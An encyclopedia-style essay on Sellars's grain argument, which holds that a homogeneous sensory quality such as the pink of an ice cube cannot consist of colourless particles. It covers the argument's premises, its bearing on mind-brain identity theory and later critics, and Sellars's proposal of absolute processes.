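# The grain argument from homogeneous sensory qualities

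## Homogeneous colour, particles and the identity of mind and brain

The grain argument in the philosophy of mind concerns colours and other sensory qualities. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89), who devised it, held that an expanse of pink appears pink in every part, however small, and that no arrangement of colourless particles could have such a quality. According to science, a brain is an arrangement of colourless particles, so the argument threatens the view that seeing pink is simply a brain state. "Grain" means the fineness of a thing's parts. The grain problem is the wider question, which later philosophers drew from the argument, of why experience seems so much smoother than brain activity, and so differently structured, if experience is brain activity.

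Sellars gave the argument its best-known form in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962). He returned to theories of mind and brain in *The Identity Approach to the Mind-Body Problem* (1965), and to colour in his Carus Lectures, delivered in 1977 and published in 1981. The versions differ a good deal. In *Sellars's Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes*, Landy (2019) follows Jay Rosenberg in observing that Sellars does not mention homogeneity in the Carus Lectures, although his reasoning there still depends on it. Grover Maxwell, a philosopher of science, restated the difficulty in *Rigid Designators and Mind-Brain Identity* (1978). The British philosopher Michael Lockwood discussed it in *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989) and in *The Grain Problem* (1993), where he calls Maxwell's statement the most lucid he has found in print.

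Sellars meant to refute a kind of materialism. Lockwood, however, believed that conscious states are brain states, so he saw the mismatch as a difficulty within a view he intended to keep.

### Two images of the world

Sellars starts from a clash between two ways of conceiving the world, which he called the manifest image and the scientific image. The manifest image is the framework in which people ordinarily observe and explain what happens around them, and its basic objects are persons and things. Science builds the scientific image by postulating entities nobody observes, such as subatomic particles and fields. The manifest image can be quite sophisticated because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wilfrid Sellars* explains, it includes careful generalization from observation and excludes only the postulation of unobserved entities. For example, learning that tomatoes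 ripen faster in warm weather improves the manifest image, but explaining their reddening by the build-up of a pigment molecule belongs to the scientific image.

Sellars gave the scientific image priority in describing and explaining the world. On his view, the tomato of everyday life is the way a system of imperceptible particles appears to human minds. Physicists ascribe shape and motion to the small constituents of things because these properties appear in physical laws. They leave out colour and smell, which do not. It is therefore unclear where the red of the tomato in the manifest image belongs, since none of the particles in the scientific image is red.

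Whether that is a problem depends on what sort of quality redness is. Sellars took colours, as people ordinarily conceive them, to be occurrent qualities, meaning qualities that a thing actually displays, as opposed to powers to cause experiences. A lump of sugar is soluble even while it is dry, because "soluble" means only that it would dissolve in water. Its whiteness, however, seems to be something it actually displays. A philosopher may reply that whiteness, too, is only a power, namely the power to look white to normal observers in daylight. A swarm of colourless particles can have that power, since it need only reflect light in the right way. But the philosopher must then account for the experience of white that the power produces, and the occurrent quality may simply reappear in that experience.

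### Ultimate homogeneity

The argument depends on a second feature of colour, its ultimate homogeneity. A thing is ultimately homogeneous in a quality P if every part of it, however small, is P. Sellars's example is a cube of pink ice, which presents itself as "a pink continuum, all the regions of which, however small, are pink".

Most properties are not like this. A bag of flour that weighs a kilogram has no smaller part that weighs a kilogram, and a rung of a ladder is not a ladder. Sellars used the ladder as an unproblematic case. Being a ladder consists in having cylindrical rungs, a rectangular frame, wooden material and so on, put together in a certain way. Once someone has listed the parts, their properties and their arrangement, nothing about being a ladder is left to explain.

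The word "ultimately" matters as well, because some properties are homogeneous only down to a certain size. Half a wooden ladder is wooden, and so is a splinter of it, but a carbon atom in the splinter is not. Sellars claims that pink is homogeneous at every size.

Homogeneity alone is not a problem for physics. A brick has mass all the way through, which is not puzzling because its particles have mass too. Pink is harder to explain because it is homogeneous even though the particles are not pink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument applies only to attempts to reduce sensory qualities to basic particles or mechanisms, and would no longer apply if the world turned out to have no ultimate grain.

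An object need not be all one colour to be ultimately homogeneous in colour. Sellars points out that an ice cube of several colours is not homogeneous in pink, but is still ultimately homogeneous in being coloured, since each of its parts has some colour. The same is true of a sunset that shades continuously from red to yellow, where perhaps no two neighbouring strips match exactly. David Rosenthal, a philosopher of mind whose 2015 discussion Landy examines at length, likewise defines a mental expanse of colour as ultimately homogeneous if every proper part of it (every part short of the whole) exhibits some mental colour quality.

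### Three things "smooth" can mean

People who call an experience smooth or continuous may be making any of three claims, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim about a homogeneous expanse of colour is that the observer notices no gaps in it. A lawn seen from an aeroplane is an unbroken green in this sense, even though there is soil between the blades of grass. A stronger claim is that the expanse has no gaps, whether or not anyone would notice them, and this is not true of the lawn. The last claim is that the expanse has no smallest parts, so it could be divided for ever.

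The last two properties, having no gaps and having no smallest parts, are independent, though they are easily confused. A floor of indivisible tiles laid with nothing between them has no gaps, but it does have smallest parts. The fractions between 0 and 1 have no smallest stretch, because there is always a third fraction between any two, but they do have gaps, such as the one at the square root of one half, which is not a fraction.

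Ultimate homogeneity does not require endless division. A floor made of indivisible pink tiles meets the definition, because every part of it is pink, even though division ends at the tiles. Sellars's word "continuum" suggests that he also believed in endless division, but the argument does not seem to need it. If vision scientists showed that a person's visual field consists of a very large number of minimal pink patches, someone would still have to explain how one pink patch could consist of many colourless particles.

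Critics have objected most strongly to the step from the weakest claim to a stronger one. C. A. Hooker, in a 1977 critique that Landy quotes, complains that people commonly move from "I do not explicitly experience X" as having some feature to "I experience X" as lacking it. Hooker is surely right that this inference is bad, since someone can fail to see colour as made up of uncoloured parts without seeing that it has no such parts. Landy answers that Sellars never makes the inference, because he treats homogeneity as part of the concept of colour rather than reporting what he fails to notice. This clears Sellars of the fallacy, but he still needs a reason to think that the concept is like that and that it is true of anything.

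Rosenthal makes a related point about physical objects. Any visible part of a coloured surface is coloured, but surfaces also have parts too small to see, and we cannot tell what those are like from how the surface looks. A surface can therefore look ultimately homogeneous without being so. It is harder to say whether an experience can also differ from how it seems to the person who has it, and much of the later dispute depends on that question.

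### The theories at stake

The identity theory holds that each kind of experience is a kind of brain state. Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, lists its advocates as U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart, David Lewis and David Armstrong, in works from 1956 to 1968. Smart's example was the experience of a yellowish-orange patch. On his account, a woman who reports such an experience is saying roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange in good light. She does not say what that something is, and a physiologist may discover that it is a certain process in her brain, much as physicists discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge. Lockwood accepts the identity, but he rejects this account of the report because he thinks it implies that a person blind from birth could understand the report as fully as anyone else.

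If an experience is identical to a brain process, whatever is true of one is true of the other, so a single quality that the experience has and the process lacks would refute the identity theory. In 1965 Sellars addressed the version of the theory held by Herbert Feigl, his former colleague at Iowa and Minnesota. In *The Identity Approach to the Mind-Body Problem*, Sellars writes that he is inclined to think the theory "either very exciting but false, or true but relatively uninteresting".

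Functionalism may seem a natural response to the mismatch between experience and brain. It holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that leads in turn to wincing and wanting the pain to stop. Lockwood compares the idea to describing a computer's software rather than its circuits. A person working on a spreadsheet deals with columns and sums, not with the voltages in the chip. If awareness likewise involves only the high-level roles of brain states, we should not expect the details of cells and ions to show up in experience.

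Sellars was an early functionalist, but only about thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes him as facing two mind-body problems, one about thinking and another about sensing, and as treating sensations separately, with an emphasis on their intrinsic character. The grain argument belongs to the second problem. Believing that the ice is pink may well be a matter of causal and inferential role. But Sellars thought that such roles could not account for the pink that a person sees, over and above anything she believes.

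Functionalists often add that different physical states can play the same role, so that a human being and an octopus might both be in pain despite having very different nervous systems. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and it has given rise to another "grain problem", which is unrelated to homogeneous colour. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that mental states appear multiply realizable because philosophers classify them coarsely, counting human pain and octopus pain as one kind, but classify brain states so finely that hardly any two animals share one. They claimed that mental and neural kinds would correspond if both were classified at the same grain.

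Kenneth Aizawa, in the blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* (2007), objected that the metaphor is clear enough for psychology, where vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision are successively narrower kinds, but that nobody had said what the corresponding series for brains would be. Nikolinakos (2020), in *The Synesthetic Experience of Color and the Grain Argument*, uses Sellars's label, "grain argument", for Bechtel and Mundale's reasoning. But Bechtel and Mundale's question is how narrowly scientists should draw their categories, and answering it would not explain how a brain made of separate cells could contain, or be, an unbroken expanse of pink.

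When a person looks at an evenly pink surface, something seems to be present that is pink in every part. If the surface has this quality, then a system of particles has it, although none of the particles is pink. If the person's experience has it instead, the same difficulty arises, because on the identity theory the experience is a state of the brain, which is also a system of colourless particles. *Wilfrid Sellars' Refutation of Physical Reductive Materialism* sets out the argument in these two stages, first for physical objects and then for persons and their neurons. Sellars held that every property of a system consists of properties of its parts and relations between them, and he could not see how being pink throughout could consist of anything that colourless parts have or do. Someone who wants to keep the identity must explain how it could, give up Sellars's principle, or deny that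 the experience really has the quality it seems to have.

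## The pink ice cube and its colourless particles

Sellars (1962), in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, introduces the ice cube while asking how an everyday object is related to the particles that physicists find in it. He considers three answers. First, the object may simply be the particles, as a forest is a number of trees. Second, the everyday object may be what really exists, and talk of particles only an abstract or symbolic way of representing it. Third, the particles may be what really exists, and the everyday object the way they appear to human minds. Sellars uses the ice cube to reject the first answer. He says little about the second, though he grants that able philosophers have defended it, and he concludes that everyday objects are appearances.

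### The argument in steps

The comparison with the forest is not absurd on its face, since an object can have a property that none of its parts has. Sellars's ladder is one example, and a checkerboard is another. To be a checkerboard is to have sixty-four equal squares in eight rows of eight, alternately dark and light. Someone who knew the colour and position of every square could tell whether the board was a checkerboard without learning anything else.

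Sellars draws the principle of reducibility from such cases. According to this principle, which he says he is formulating only approximately, every property of a system must consist in facts about its parts. Suppose a law of nature made a pink glow fill any region where particles fell into a certain arrangement. The arrangement would determine whether the region was pink, but being pink would not consist in the particles being arranged that way, so the principle rules out such a property.

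Put in steps, the argument about the ice cube runs:

1. The ice cube of everyday life is pink through and through.
2. Every property of a system consists of properties of its parts and relations between them.
3. The particles that physicists find in ice have no colour or other perceptible quality.
4. Being pink through and through does not consist in colourless particles' having certain qualities and standing in certain relations.
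5. So no system of such particles is pink through and through (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So the ice cube of everyday life is not a system of such particles (from 1 and 5).

The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to deny a premise. Sellars words premise 4 cautiously, saying that it "does not seem plausible" to treat the pink cube like the ladder, and he doesn't prove that doing so would be wrong. A recipe for a ladder mentions only shapes, sizes, materials and positions, and a chemist could then write a recipe for wood. A recipe for a checkerboard mentions dark and light, so it is complete only if there are recipes for those too. A recipe for pink could mention only properties such as mass, charge and position, and it is hard to see how any combination of those would make a thing pink, rather than just make it reflect certain wavelengths of light.

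Sellars claims that the everyday framework as a whole, including its coloured objects, is not a true account of what there is. He does not conclude that ice cubes are colourless. Within the everyday framework, he says, calling a visible object colourless is as absurd as saying that a triangle has no shape.

Sellars considers an objection that he traces to G. E. Moore, who defended common sense. According to this objection, we know that there are chairs and tables, and chairs and tables as we ordinarily think of them have perceptible qualities, so they cannot be appearances of things that lack such qualities. Sellars replies that this reasoning stays within the framework whose truth is in question. Similarly, a chess player may know for certain that bishops move diagonally without having shown that chess describes anything.

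A better defence of the framework is that people use it very successfully to get around in the world. Sellars thinks scientists can explain this success, because everyday objects and systems of particles share enough structure for beliefs about the objects to guide action. The explanation works best for shape and position. The shared structure is looser for colour, because surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look exactly the same pink.

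### Four claims that cannot all be true

The premises can be rearranged into four claims, any three of which rule out the other: the ice cube is a system of colourless particles; it is pink through and through; every property of a system consists in facts about its parts; and being pink through and through does not consist in facts about colourless parts.

In the last of his Carus Lectures, Sellars asks how a person who consists of colourless particles can be in a state that somehow involves pink. Landy describes four positions that Sellars compares there. Each amounts to giving up one of the four claims about the ice cube, applied to a person instead.

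| Claim given up | What this means for the ice cube | Corresponding view of persons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is a system of colourless particles | Particles are only a way of representing the cube | Substance dualism: a non-physical substance has the experience |
| It is pink | The pink cube is an appearance of colourless particles | Epiphenomenalism, as Sellars uses the word: the pink item is a non-physical thing in its own right, and not a state of the person |
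| Every property of a system consists in facts about its parts | Pink is a new property of the whole | Emergent or "wholistic" materialism |
| Pink does not consist in facts about colourless parts | Being pink is a certain arrangement of particles | Reductive materialism |

Sellars is dissatisfied with both emergence and reduction. If pink is a new property of the whole, it merely accompanies the particles for no reason anyone can give, since the laws of physics already account for everything the particles do. Sellars thinks a reductive materialist who treats pink as only an arrangement of colourless things keeps the word but denies that pink exists, and he objects that "obviously there are volumes of pink".

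As it stands, this complaint against reduction is unfair. A chemist who says that water is H₂O still accepts that water exists. Sellars has to explain why pink differs from water and from the other everyday properties that scientists have reduced.

### Why temperature reduces

Temperature is a standard example of a successful reduction. In a gas such as helium, which consists of single atoms, the absolute temperature T is fixed by the average energy of the atoms' motion:

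average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

Here m is the mass of an atom, v is its speed and k is Boltzmann's constant. The average is over a great many atoms. A single atom has energy of motion but no temperature, so temperature is not ultimately homogeneous, and nobody finds this mysterious. Half a balloonful of helium is as warm as the whole, but after enough halvings a region contains a few atoms, or none, and the word "temperature" no longer applies.

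A defender of Sellars can reply that pink differs from temperature because it applies at every scale. Temperature does not apply at very small scales, as one would expect of a property that many particles have together. Suppose the cube is pink in every region, and take a region so small that it contains one particle. By the principle of reducibility, the region's pinkness must consist in the properties of that particle, which is colourless. A region between particles contains nothing for its pinkness to consist in. This is probably the best case for homogeneity, because it derives premise 4 from the way pink is spread through the cube rather than from what seems plausible.

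However, temperature has not always looked so different from colour. Before anyone knew about molecules, an evenly warm bath could have seemed warm in every part, however small, and water seemed to be water in every part. Chemists then found that water has smallest portions, and people revised their concept of water rather than concluding that water was something other than molecules. Hooker, the critic whom Landy quotes, asks why colour should be exempt from such revision. Scientists should be able to explain why everyday descriptions of colour work as well as they do, but Hooker sees no reason why scientific concepts must keep the homogeneity of everyday ones.

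The best answer available to Sellars is that the revised concept of temperature leaves out felt warmth. When physicists identified heat with the motion of molecules, they did not mean the warmth that a bather feels, which they assigned to the bather. Temperature was easy to reduce because they had already set aside its most troublesome part, and felt warmth is now in the same position as pink. If this is right, colour differs from temperature for a reason that has nothing to do with small regions: "pink" still names a quality that things seem to display, while "temperature" has come to name a quantity that thermometers measure.

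### How much work homogeneity does

Some ultimately homogeneous properties are easy to reduce. Every region of French territory, however small, is French territory, even if it contains only a single atom or nothing at all. Such a region is French because of treaties, governments and borders, which lie outside it.

Physics has similar cases. In Newton's theory, the gravitational potential at a point is −G(m₁/r₁ + m₂/r₂ + ...), where G is the gravitational constant, the m's are the masses of the surrounding particles and the r's are their distances from the point. The potential has a value at every point in the empty space between the particles, and that value consists entirely in facts about particles elsewhere.

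The argument about the region with one particle therefore also assumes that a region's pinkness does not depend on its surroundings. This assumption is natural if pink is an occurrent quality that fills the region. But then the argument depends mainly on the claim that pink is occurrent and belongs to each region in its own right.

Some qualities seem to raise the same puzzle without being homogeneous in any interesting sense. The smell of burnt toast, for example, has no regions, so nobody can ask whether its smallest regions smell of toast. But it is just as hard to see how the experienced smell could consist of the masses and charges of odourless particles.

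These cases favour Rubenstein (2000), who in *Sellars without homogeneity* calls the doctrine of homogeneity puzzling and tries to do without it. He uses other premises that Sellars accepted to argue for the same conclusion, that a science of colourless particles cannot account for perceptual experience. His Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Sellars's philosophy of mind suggests one possible premise, that a sensation, unlike a thought, must have an intrinsic nature as well as a role. If physicists describe only how particles are organized, they will leave this nature out, whether or not it is homogeneous.

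Dropping homogeneity protects the argument from critics like Hooker, who doubt that colours are homogeneous, but it also removes what made the argument distinctive. Homogeneity is a definite feature, and one can at least ask whether a system of particles could have it. "Intrinsic nature" gives a critic much less to examine, and a functionalist about sensations will deny that they have one. The revised argument is also hardly about grain any more, since it would apply as much to the smell of toast as to an expanse of colour.

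Other readers of Sellars disagree about whether his argument needs homogeneity. Johanna Seibt thought the objections to homogeneity decisive and produced her own version of the argument without it. Landy also tried to do without it, but a referee convinced him that his drafts had relied on it all along, and he now thinks Sellars needs it. A reductive materialist can agree that seeing pink differs from merely thinking about pink, but attribute the difference to some special arrangement of colourless atoms. To rule this out, Sellars needs a feature of colour that no such arrangement could supply. That seems correct, but an intrinsic nature of the kind Rubenstein describes would serve as well, so it does not follow that the feature must be homogeneity.

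Friedman's 1982 dissertation, *Wilfrid Sellars' Refutation of Physical Reductive Materialism*, keeps the original premise. On Friedman's reading, everyday objects cannot be systems of particles because perceptible qualities are ultimately homogeneous, while the complex properties of such systems cannot be. The gravitational potential is a counterexample to the claim about systems, unless Friedman means that claim to cover only occurrent qualities.

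Friedman better explains why Sellars does not drop homogeneous qualities from the scientific picture. A theory that replaces the everyday framework must include its own account of what its users observe, or it will lose contact with the world. According to Friedman, individual things are fully observable only if there are ultimately homogeneous qualities, so the new theory must contain these qualities or successors to them. An observer plausibly needs some quality to tell a thing from its background, but a physicist reading a dial only needs the pointer to look black against white. The reading does not depend on what the pointer is like in regions a millionth of its width.

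Rosenthal finds an argument in Sellars that might close this gap, and Landy calls it the boundary argument. To pick out any part of a red triangle, one has to mark that part off with a border, real or imagined, in a contrasting colour. The border can contrast with the part only if the part has a colour. Since this is true of any part, every part of the triangle has a colour.

This seems right for every part that someone can pick out by sight, and Rosenthal does not extend it to the invisible parts of physical objects. Landy does, drawing on Kant's view that things too small to perceive are still subject to the conditions on perceiving anything. Kant thought, for example, that people with finer senses could perceive the magnetic matter that he took to move iron filings. According to Landy, nobody can represent an object, even a theoretical one, without representing some sensible quality in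 every part of it.

The extended argument gives no reason to think that the smallest parts of a pink ice cube are pink, because the quality it requires need not be colour. Landy himself mentions sound and resistance to pressure as alternatives. A cube whose smallest parts resisted pressure but had no colour would satisfy his condition.

### New properties, surfaces and powers

A critic who wants to keep the cube both pink and physical can deny the principle of reducibility. The critic may say that wholes have properties their parts lack, and that nobody has shown that all such properties must consist in facts about the parts. Sellars supports the principle mainly with the example of a ladder, and one example that fits the principle cannot establish it for every property.

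Sellars can fairly answer that familiar examples of new properties turn out to be like the ladder. No atom in a rubber band is elastic, but the band is, because its long molecules uncoil when someone pulls it and coil up again afterwards. If pink is the one property of an ice cube that does not fit this pattern, the critic should explain what difference it makes, given that the laws of physics already predict how the ice melts and which light it lets through. This demand is reasonable, but it does not refute the critic, who may hold that some laws connecting arrangements of particles with colours have no further explanation.

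Another reply is that colour belongs only to surfaces. A tomato can be red on the outside whatever colour it is inside, so perhaps nothing is pink through and through. The translucent ice cube suits Sellars better than a tomato would, because its colour seems to fill a volume. But his argument does not depend on volumes. A surface can also be divided into regions as small as one likes, so the same questions arise about a tomato's red skin.

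Real pink ice is more awkward for Sellars. It is mostly clear ice with a little dye in it, and the dye absorbs some of the green light. The fraction of green light that gets through falls exponentially with the thickness of the ice. If a cube three centimetres thick lets through half of the green light, a shaving 0.3 millimetres thick, which is a hundredth as thick, lets through 0.5 to the power of 1/100, or about 99.3 per cent, so it will look practically colourless.

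Anyone can see, without a theory of particles, that blue seawater is clear in a glass. So a person who stays within the manifest image and cuts the ice thinner and thinner has some reason to deny that every region of it is pink. Sellars claimed that the cube "presents itself" as pink throughout, and an uncut cube may well still look that way to someone who knows that its shavings are clear. But then homogeneity is a fact about how the cube looks, and is not good evidence of what the cube is like.

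A physicist would most naturally reply that the pink of the ice is only a power to look pink to observers. Landy quotes Daniel Dennett taking this side in his 1981 reply to the Carus Lectures. Dennett grants that there are volumes of pink in an obvious sense, since he can put the pink ice back in the refrigerator, where it goes on existing in the dark. But "pink" in this sense does not mean occurrent pink, and he finds it far from obvious that there are volumes of occurrent pink.

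Sellars denies that the everyday concept of a colour is the concept of a power. He argued that people must understand what it is for a thing to be red before they can understand what it is for a thing to look red, so "red" cannot originally have meant "having the power to look red". He may be right about which concept comes first, but that does not settle what ice is like. Sellars and Dennett have similar views about the ice itself, since Sellars also believes that the particles are colourless and merely appear pink to people. But Sellars thinks that when the cube looks pink to someone, pink must somehow be present in that person's experience, and Dennett does not.

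## The sensation of pink and Sellars's remedy

If an ice cube is really a system of colourless particles that merely appears pink, we need to explain what happens in a person when something appears pink. Sellars's explanation starts from cases of error, in which people have an experience they would describe as seeing a red triangle when nothing in front of them is red or triangular. *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) sketches the usual scientific account, on which the person has a "sensation of a red triangle" whether or not a red triangle is there. A red triangular object usually causes this sensation, but other things sometimes do. A baby can have the sensation long before anything can look red and triangular to the baby in the way it does to an adult.

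Since the seventeenth century, many philosophers have held that colours really belong to such sensations and not to objects. Sellars takes this second step in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, which moves the puzzle from the ice to the mind. In the scientific image, the person who has the sensation is also a system of colourless particles, so the sensation now has to be reconciled with what neurophysiologists find in the brain. Sellars compares this to the problem of reconciling the physicist Arthur Eddington's two tables, the solid one of everyday life and the mostly empty one that physicists describe.

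Homogeneity makes it hard to fit the sensation of pink into an account of neurons, as it did for the ice and its particles. A state of a group of neurons divides into states of smaller groups, but only down to single neurons, whose states are not states of a group. Sellars adds that going down to the chemistry inside the cells does not help. He also denies that the particles in the relevant part of the cortex could each be pink, because he thinks it makes no sense to call the particles of physics coloured.

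Sellars could say that the pink of the ice was really somewhere else, but that answer is hard to repeat for the brain state. If a materialist says that the brain state is not pink either and only appears pink to its owner, then this appearing must be another state of the same brain, which raises the same question. Sellars concludes that if every such state is just colourless particles acting on one another, then the world contains no colour, and nobody has explained why there seems to be any.

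The obvious objection is that a representation need not have the qualities it represents. The word "pink" on this page, for example, is black. Sellars accepts this for thoughts. He compares a thought to castling in chess, which players can do with wooden pieces, ivory pieces or marks on paper, because the move is defined by its role in the game. But he thinks people understand sensations by comparing them with coloured and shaped things, not by describing their role. The objection therefore succeeds if sensing pink is enough like thinking about pink, and Sellars devotes much of his philosophy of perception to arguing that it is not.

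### What the identity theory identifies

In *The identity approach to the mind-body problem*, Sellars applies these ideas to Feigl's claim that "raw feels", the felt qualities of sensations, are identical to brain states. Feigl meant this as a scientific discovery, not a claim about what words mean. Sellars concludes that the theory is either exciting but false or true but rather uninteresting, depending on which science is supposed to describe the brain states.

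If "brain state" means a state described by neurophysiology of the present kind, with more detail added, then a raw feel would have to consist of facts about neurons and their parts, which Sellars thinks the grain argument rules out. If it means any state that a finished science will ascribe to brains, then raw feels may well be brain states, but only because that science may include basic terms for raw feels alongside its terms for particles.

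The history of electricity illustrates the difference. Some nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electrical effects by the mechanics of a hidden medium, and they failed. Electricity is still physical, partly because physicists came to treat charge as a basic quantity. Someone who predicted in 1850 that electricity would turn out to be "physical" would have been right without predicting much. Sellars accepts the identity theory only in this weak form. Metapsychology's *In the Space of Reasons*, a review of his collected essays, also describes him as endorsing a weak identity theory while denying that it accounts for raw feels in people considered as neurological systems.

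Lockwood cites the 1965 paper as the source of the grain problem, although Sellars had already set out the difficulty about neurons in 1962. Lockwood supposes that introspection makes us aware of brain states as they are in themselves, and asks why they then seem so unlike anything a physiologist would expect. Sellars could not have accepted this version of the problem, because he denied that merely having a sensation gives anyone knowledge of what it is like.

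His reason comes from a puzzle in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* about three claims that cannot all be true:

- Having a sensation of red involves knowing, without inference, that something is red.
- The ability to have sensations does not have to be learned.
- The ability to know that something is red does have to be learned.

Sellars gives up the first claim. A newborn has sensations but does not yet know any facts about them.

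Sellars holds that having a sensation does not reveal its nature, so he cannot establish that the sensation of pink is homogeneous by inspecting one. He argues instead from the way people form the concept of a sensation. They start with the concept of a pink cube and use it as a model for the state that such cubes normally cause in them. The sensation must therefore have something that corresponds to the cube's pinkness, including the fact that the cube is pink throughout.

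However, some features of a model may not apply to the thing modelled. Physicists once modelled light on waves in water and concluded that light must travel through a medium too. They later gave up the medium but still described light as a wave. Sellars needs to show that homogeneity is more like the wave than the medium, since otherwise scientists could drop it as they learned more about sensations.

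### The same content in a different form

Sellars had earlier said that sensations have qualities analogous to the colours of things. In the third of his Carus Lectures, on whether consciousness is physical, he made the bolder claim that the pinkness of a sensation is "the same 'content'" as the pinkness of the ice "in a different categorial 'form'", rather than another quality that resembles it.

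A category here is a very general kind of item, such as a thing, a state or a process. People once took a flame to be a portion of a substance, fire. Chemists now treat it as a process in which hot gases react and give off light. They still accept that flames exist, but classify them differently. Sellars thinks something similar happens to the cube of pink. In the everyday framework it is an ingredient of the ice, and the theorist of perception reclassifies it as a state of the perceiver.

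This explains why he finds reductive materialism absurd. On his account, the theorist begins with the pink that everyone is aware of and asks what it belongs to, rather than introducing sensations and then discovering that they are pink. He thinks a theorist who answers that the pink is really a complicated arrangement of colourless items has changed the subject, because the arrangement lacks the content that the theorist set out to classify. Physicists who reduced temperature could treat felt warmth as a sensation in the perceiver, but a theorist who reduces the sensation itself has no further perceiver to whom the felt quality could be assigned.

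But the flame example also supports the other side, because chemists both reclassified flames and reduced them, explaining everything a flame does by the reactions of molecules. So an item can change category and still turn out to consist of parts quite unlike it. Whatever prevents this for pink must be something about its content, and Sellars's claim that the content passes unchanged into the sensation seems to assume what a materialist would deny. Something undoubtedly looks pink to someone, but it takes a theory to conclude from this that there is a volume of pink, in the ice or in the perceiver.

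James Cornman, an American philosopher who debated the issue with Sellars for years, disputed this point. In *Materialism and Sensations* (1971), he defended a view he called adverbial materialism. According to Cornman, "she has a sensation of pink" misleadingly suggests that a woman stands in a relation to a pink item. He thought it better to say that she senses pinkly, as one might say that she walks quickly. Cornman concluded that her sensing can be a brain event, since nothing inside her has to be pink for her to sense pinkly.

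Sellars used the same grammar. He wrote that a person "senses a-cube-of-pinkly" to avoid suggesting that there is a little pink cube for the person to inspect. But he used the adverb to specify what sort of item the pink is, not to remove the pink. He and Cornman still disagreed in 1976, when Sellars objected to Cornman's theory of perceiving at a meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association and Cornman replied in *Sellars on Scientific Realism and Perceiving*.

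Cornman seems right that "she senses pinkly" does not logically entail "something in her is pink". But he still has to explain what makes one brain event a sensing pinkly and another a sensing greenly, and why the first seems like an unbroken expanse to the person having it. Changing the grammar neither answers these questions nor shows that they have no physical answer.

### What is wrong with the other views

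The three other views of persons that Sellars compares are substance dualism, emergent materialism and epiphenomenalism. According to Landy, Sellars finds that none of them explains enough.

Substance dualism has the advantage that the principle of reducibility does not apply to a mind without parts, since such a mind can be in a state that does not consist of facts about its parts. But the dualist introduces a new kind of thing mainly to accommodate colour, and cannot say why damage to one region at the back of the brain should leave a mind unable to see colour.

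Emergent materialists hold that sensing pink is a new state of the whole brain. Sellars objects that if particles are the only basic things, the whole brain is just a great many particles, and there is nothing further to have the new state. An emergentist can reply that this objection only restates the disputed principle of reducibility.

Epiphenomenalism comes closest to Sellars's own solution, since it doesn't require pink items to be made of colourless parts. It holds that brain events produce these items, but that the items have no effects. Sellars finds this unacceptable because he believes that "to be is to make a difference". A simpler reason to doubt it is that if pink items have no effects, they don't affect what anyone says, so philosophers would have written the same lectures about pink ice cubes even if there had never been any pink.

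Sellars proposes to change the account of the particles, whereas all these views keep the physicists' account and look for something the pink could belong to.

### A world of processes

People ordinarily think of a process as something that happens to a thing and could not occur without it, as when a kettle boils or a bell rings. But some sentences describe a process without mentioning any such thing. In "It is raining," the word "it" does not refer to something that does the raining. The English philosopher C. D. Broad called these absolute processes, and Sellars took over the term. Another of his examples is a musical tone. A violin may cause a C sharp, but someone can think of the C sharp simply as something going on, rather than as a change in a violin.

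Sellars then tentatively proposes that everything in the world is like this, and that objects, even electrons, are patterns of absolute processes. A whirlpool is a rough analogy, since it lasts for hours and drifts downstream although no particular water stays in it. The analogy is imperfect because water is itself a stuff, whereas on Sellars's view nothing underlies the processes.

Sensings are absolute processes too. When someone looks at pink ice, a pink process goes on, much as a C sharp sounds. The pink process is not a property of a particle or group of particles, and it does not consist of colourless processes. Sellars suggests that a future science might describe some objects, such as neurons in the visual cortex, as patterns that include sensings. If so, present-day neurophysiologists leave something out when they describe a neuron only as a system of molecules.

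In such a world, the grain argument no longer leads to an impossibility. It showed at most that pink cannot be built from colourless ingredients, and now one of the ingredients is pink. Similarly, if a mosaic contains a pink tile, nobody needs to explain how the white tiles produce the pink. The principle of reducibility also holds, because the properties of the whole still come only from its ingredients and their relations.

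Sellars obtained this result by adding to the list of basic ingredients, and an emergentist could object that he still hasn't explained why pink processes occur in brains and apparently nowhere else. He can answer that every science has basic laws it does not explain further, but the emergentist, whom he criticized for accepting unexplained connections, could have said the same. His advantage is that a sensing can act on other processes on an equal footing, whereas the emergentist's new property had no effects. In *Wondering where the yellow went*, his reply to the lectures, Dennett admires how patiently Sellars eliminates the alternatives but calls the remaining ontology "metaphysically extravagant".

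Another gap concerns the size and shape of sensings. The pink someone sees seems spread out, and a cube of it seems to have a front and sides. An absolute process would have to be spread out in some corresponding way while being an ingredient of neurons, which are much smaller than an ice cube and scattered through a folded sheet of tissue. Sellars needs to explain either how many neurons can share one sensing or, if each neuron has its own, how a great many small sensings make up a single cube.

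### Seibt's defence of the process reading

Seibt (2016), in *How to Naturalize Sensory Consciousness and Intentionality within a Process Monism*, argues that absolute processes are central to Sellars's philosophy, though many commentators have treated them as a late oddity. She quotes him describing a world of "pure episode" in 1958, writing in 1962 that the qualities of sense are "a dimension of natural process", and calling the world an "ongoing tissue of goings-on" in the Carus Lectures. These passages show that he held the view, in some form, for more than twenty years.

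Seibt also offers a reason why Sellars never worked out his philosophy of pure process in detail. Sellars thought that philosophers should take their most general categories from successful scientific theories. As long as scientists described the world in terms of kinds of things, a detailed philosophy of pure process would have been speculation. In 1958 he called the idea of the world as pure process a regulative ideal, an aim that guides inquiry before anyone can reach it, because science did not yet have the concepts it required. Seibt therefore thinks Sellars left the idea sketchy on principle, and not from the lack of conviction that critics saw in it.

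Scientists who study self-organization, nonlinear dynamics and embodied cognition (which treats thinking as an interaction between brain, body and surroundings) now describe organized activity rather than kinds of things, so she thinks philosophers can develop the process view with their help.

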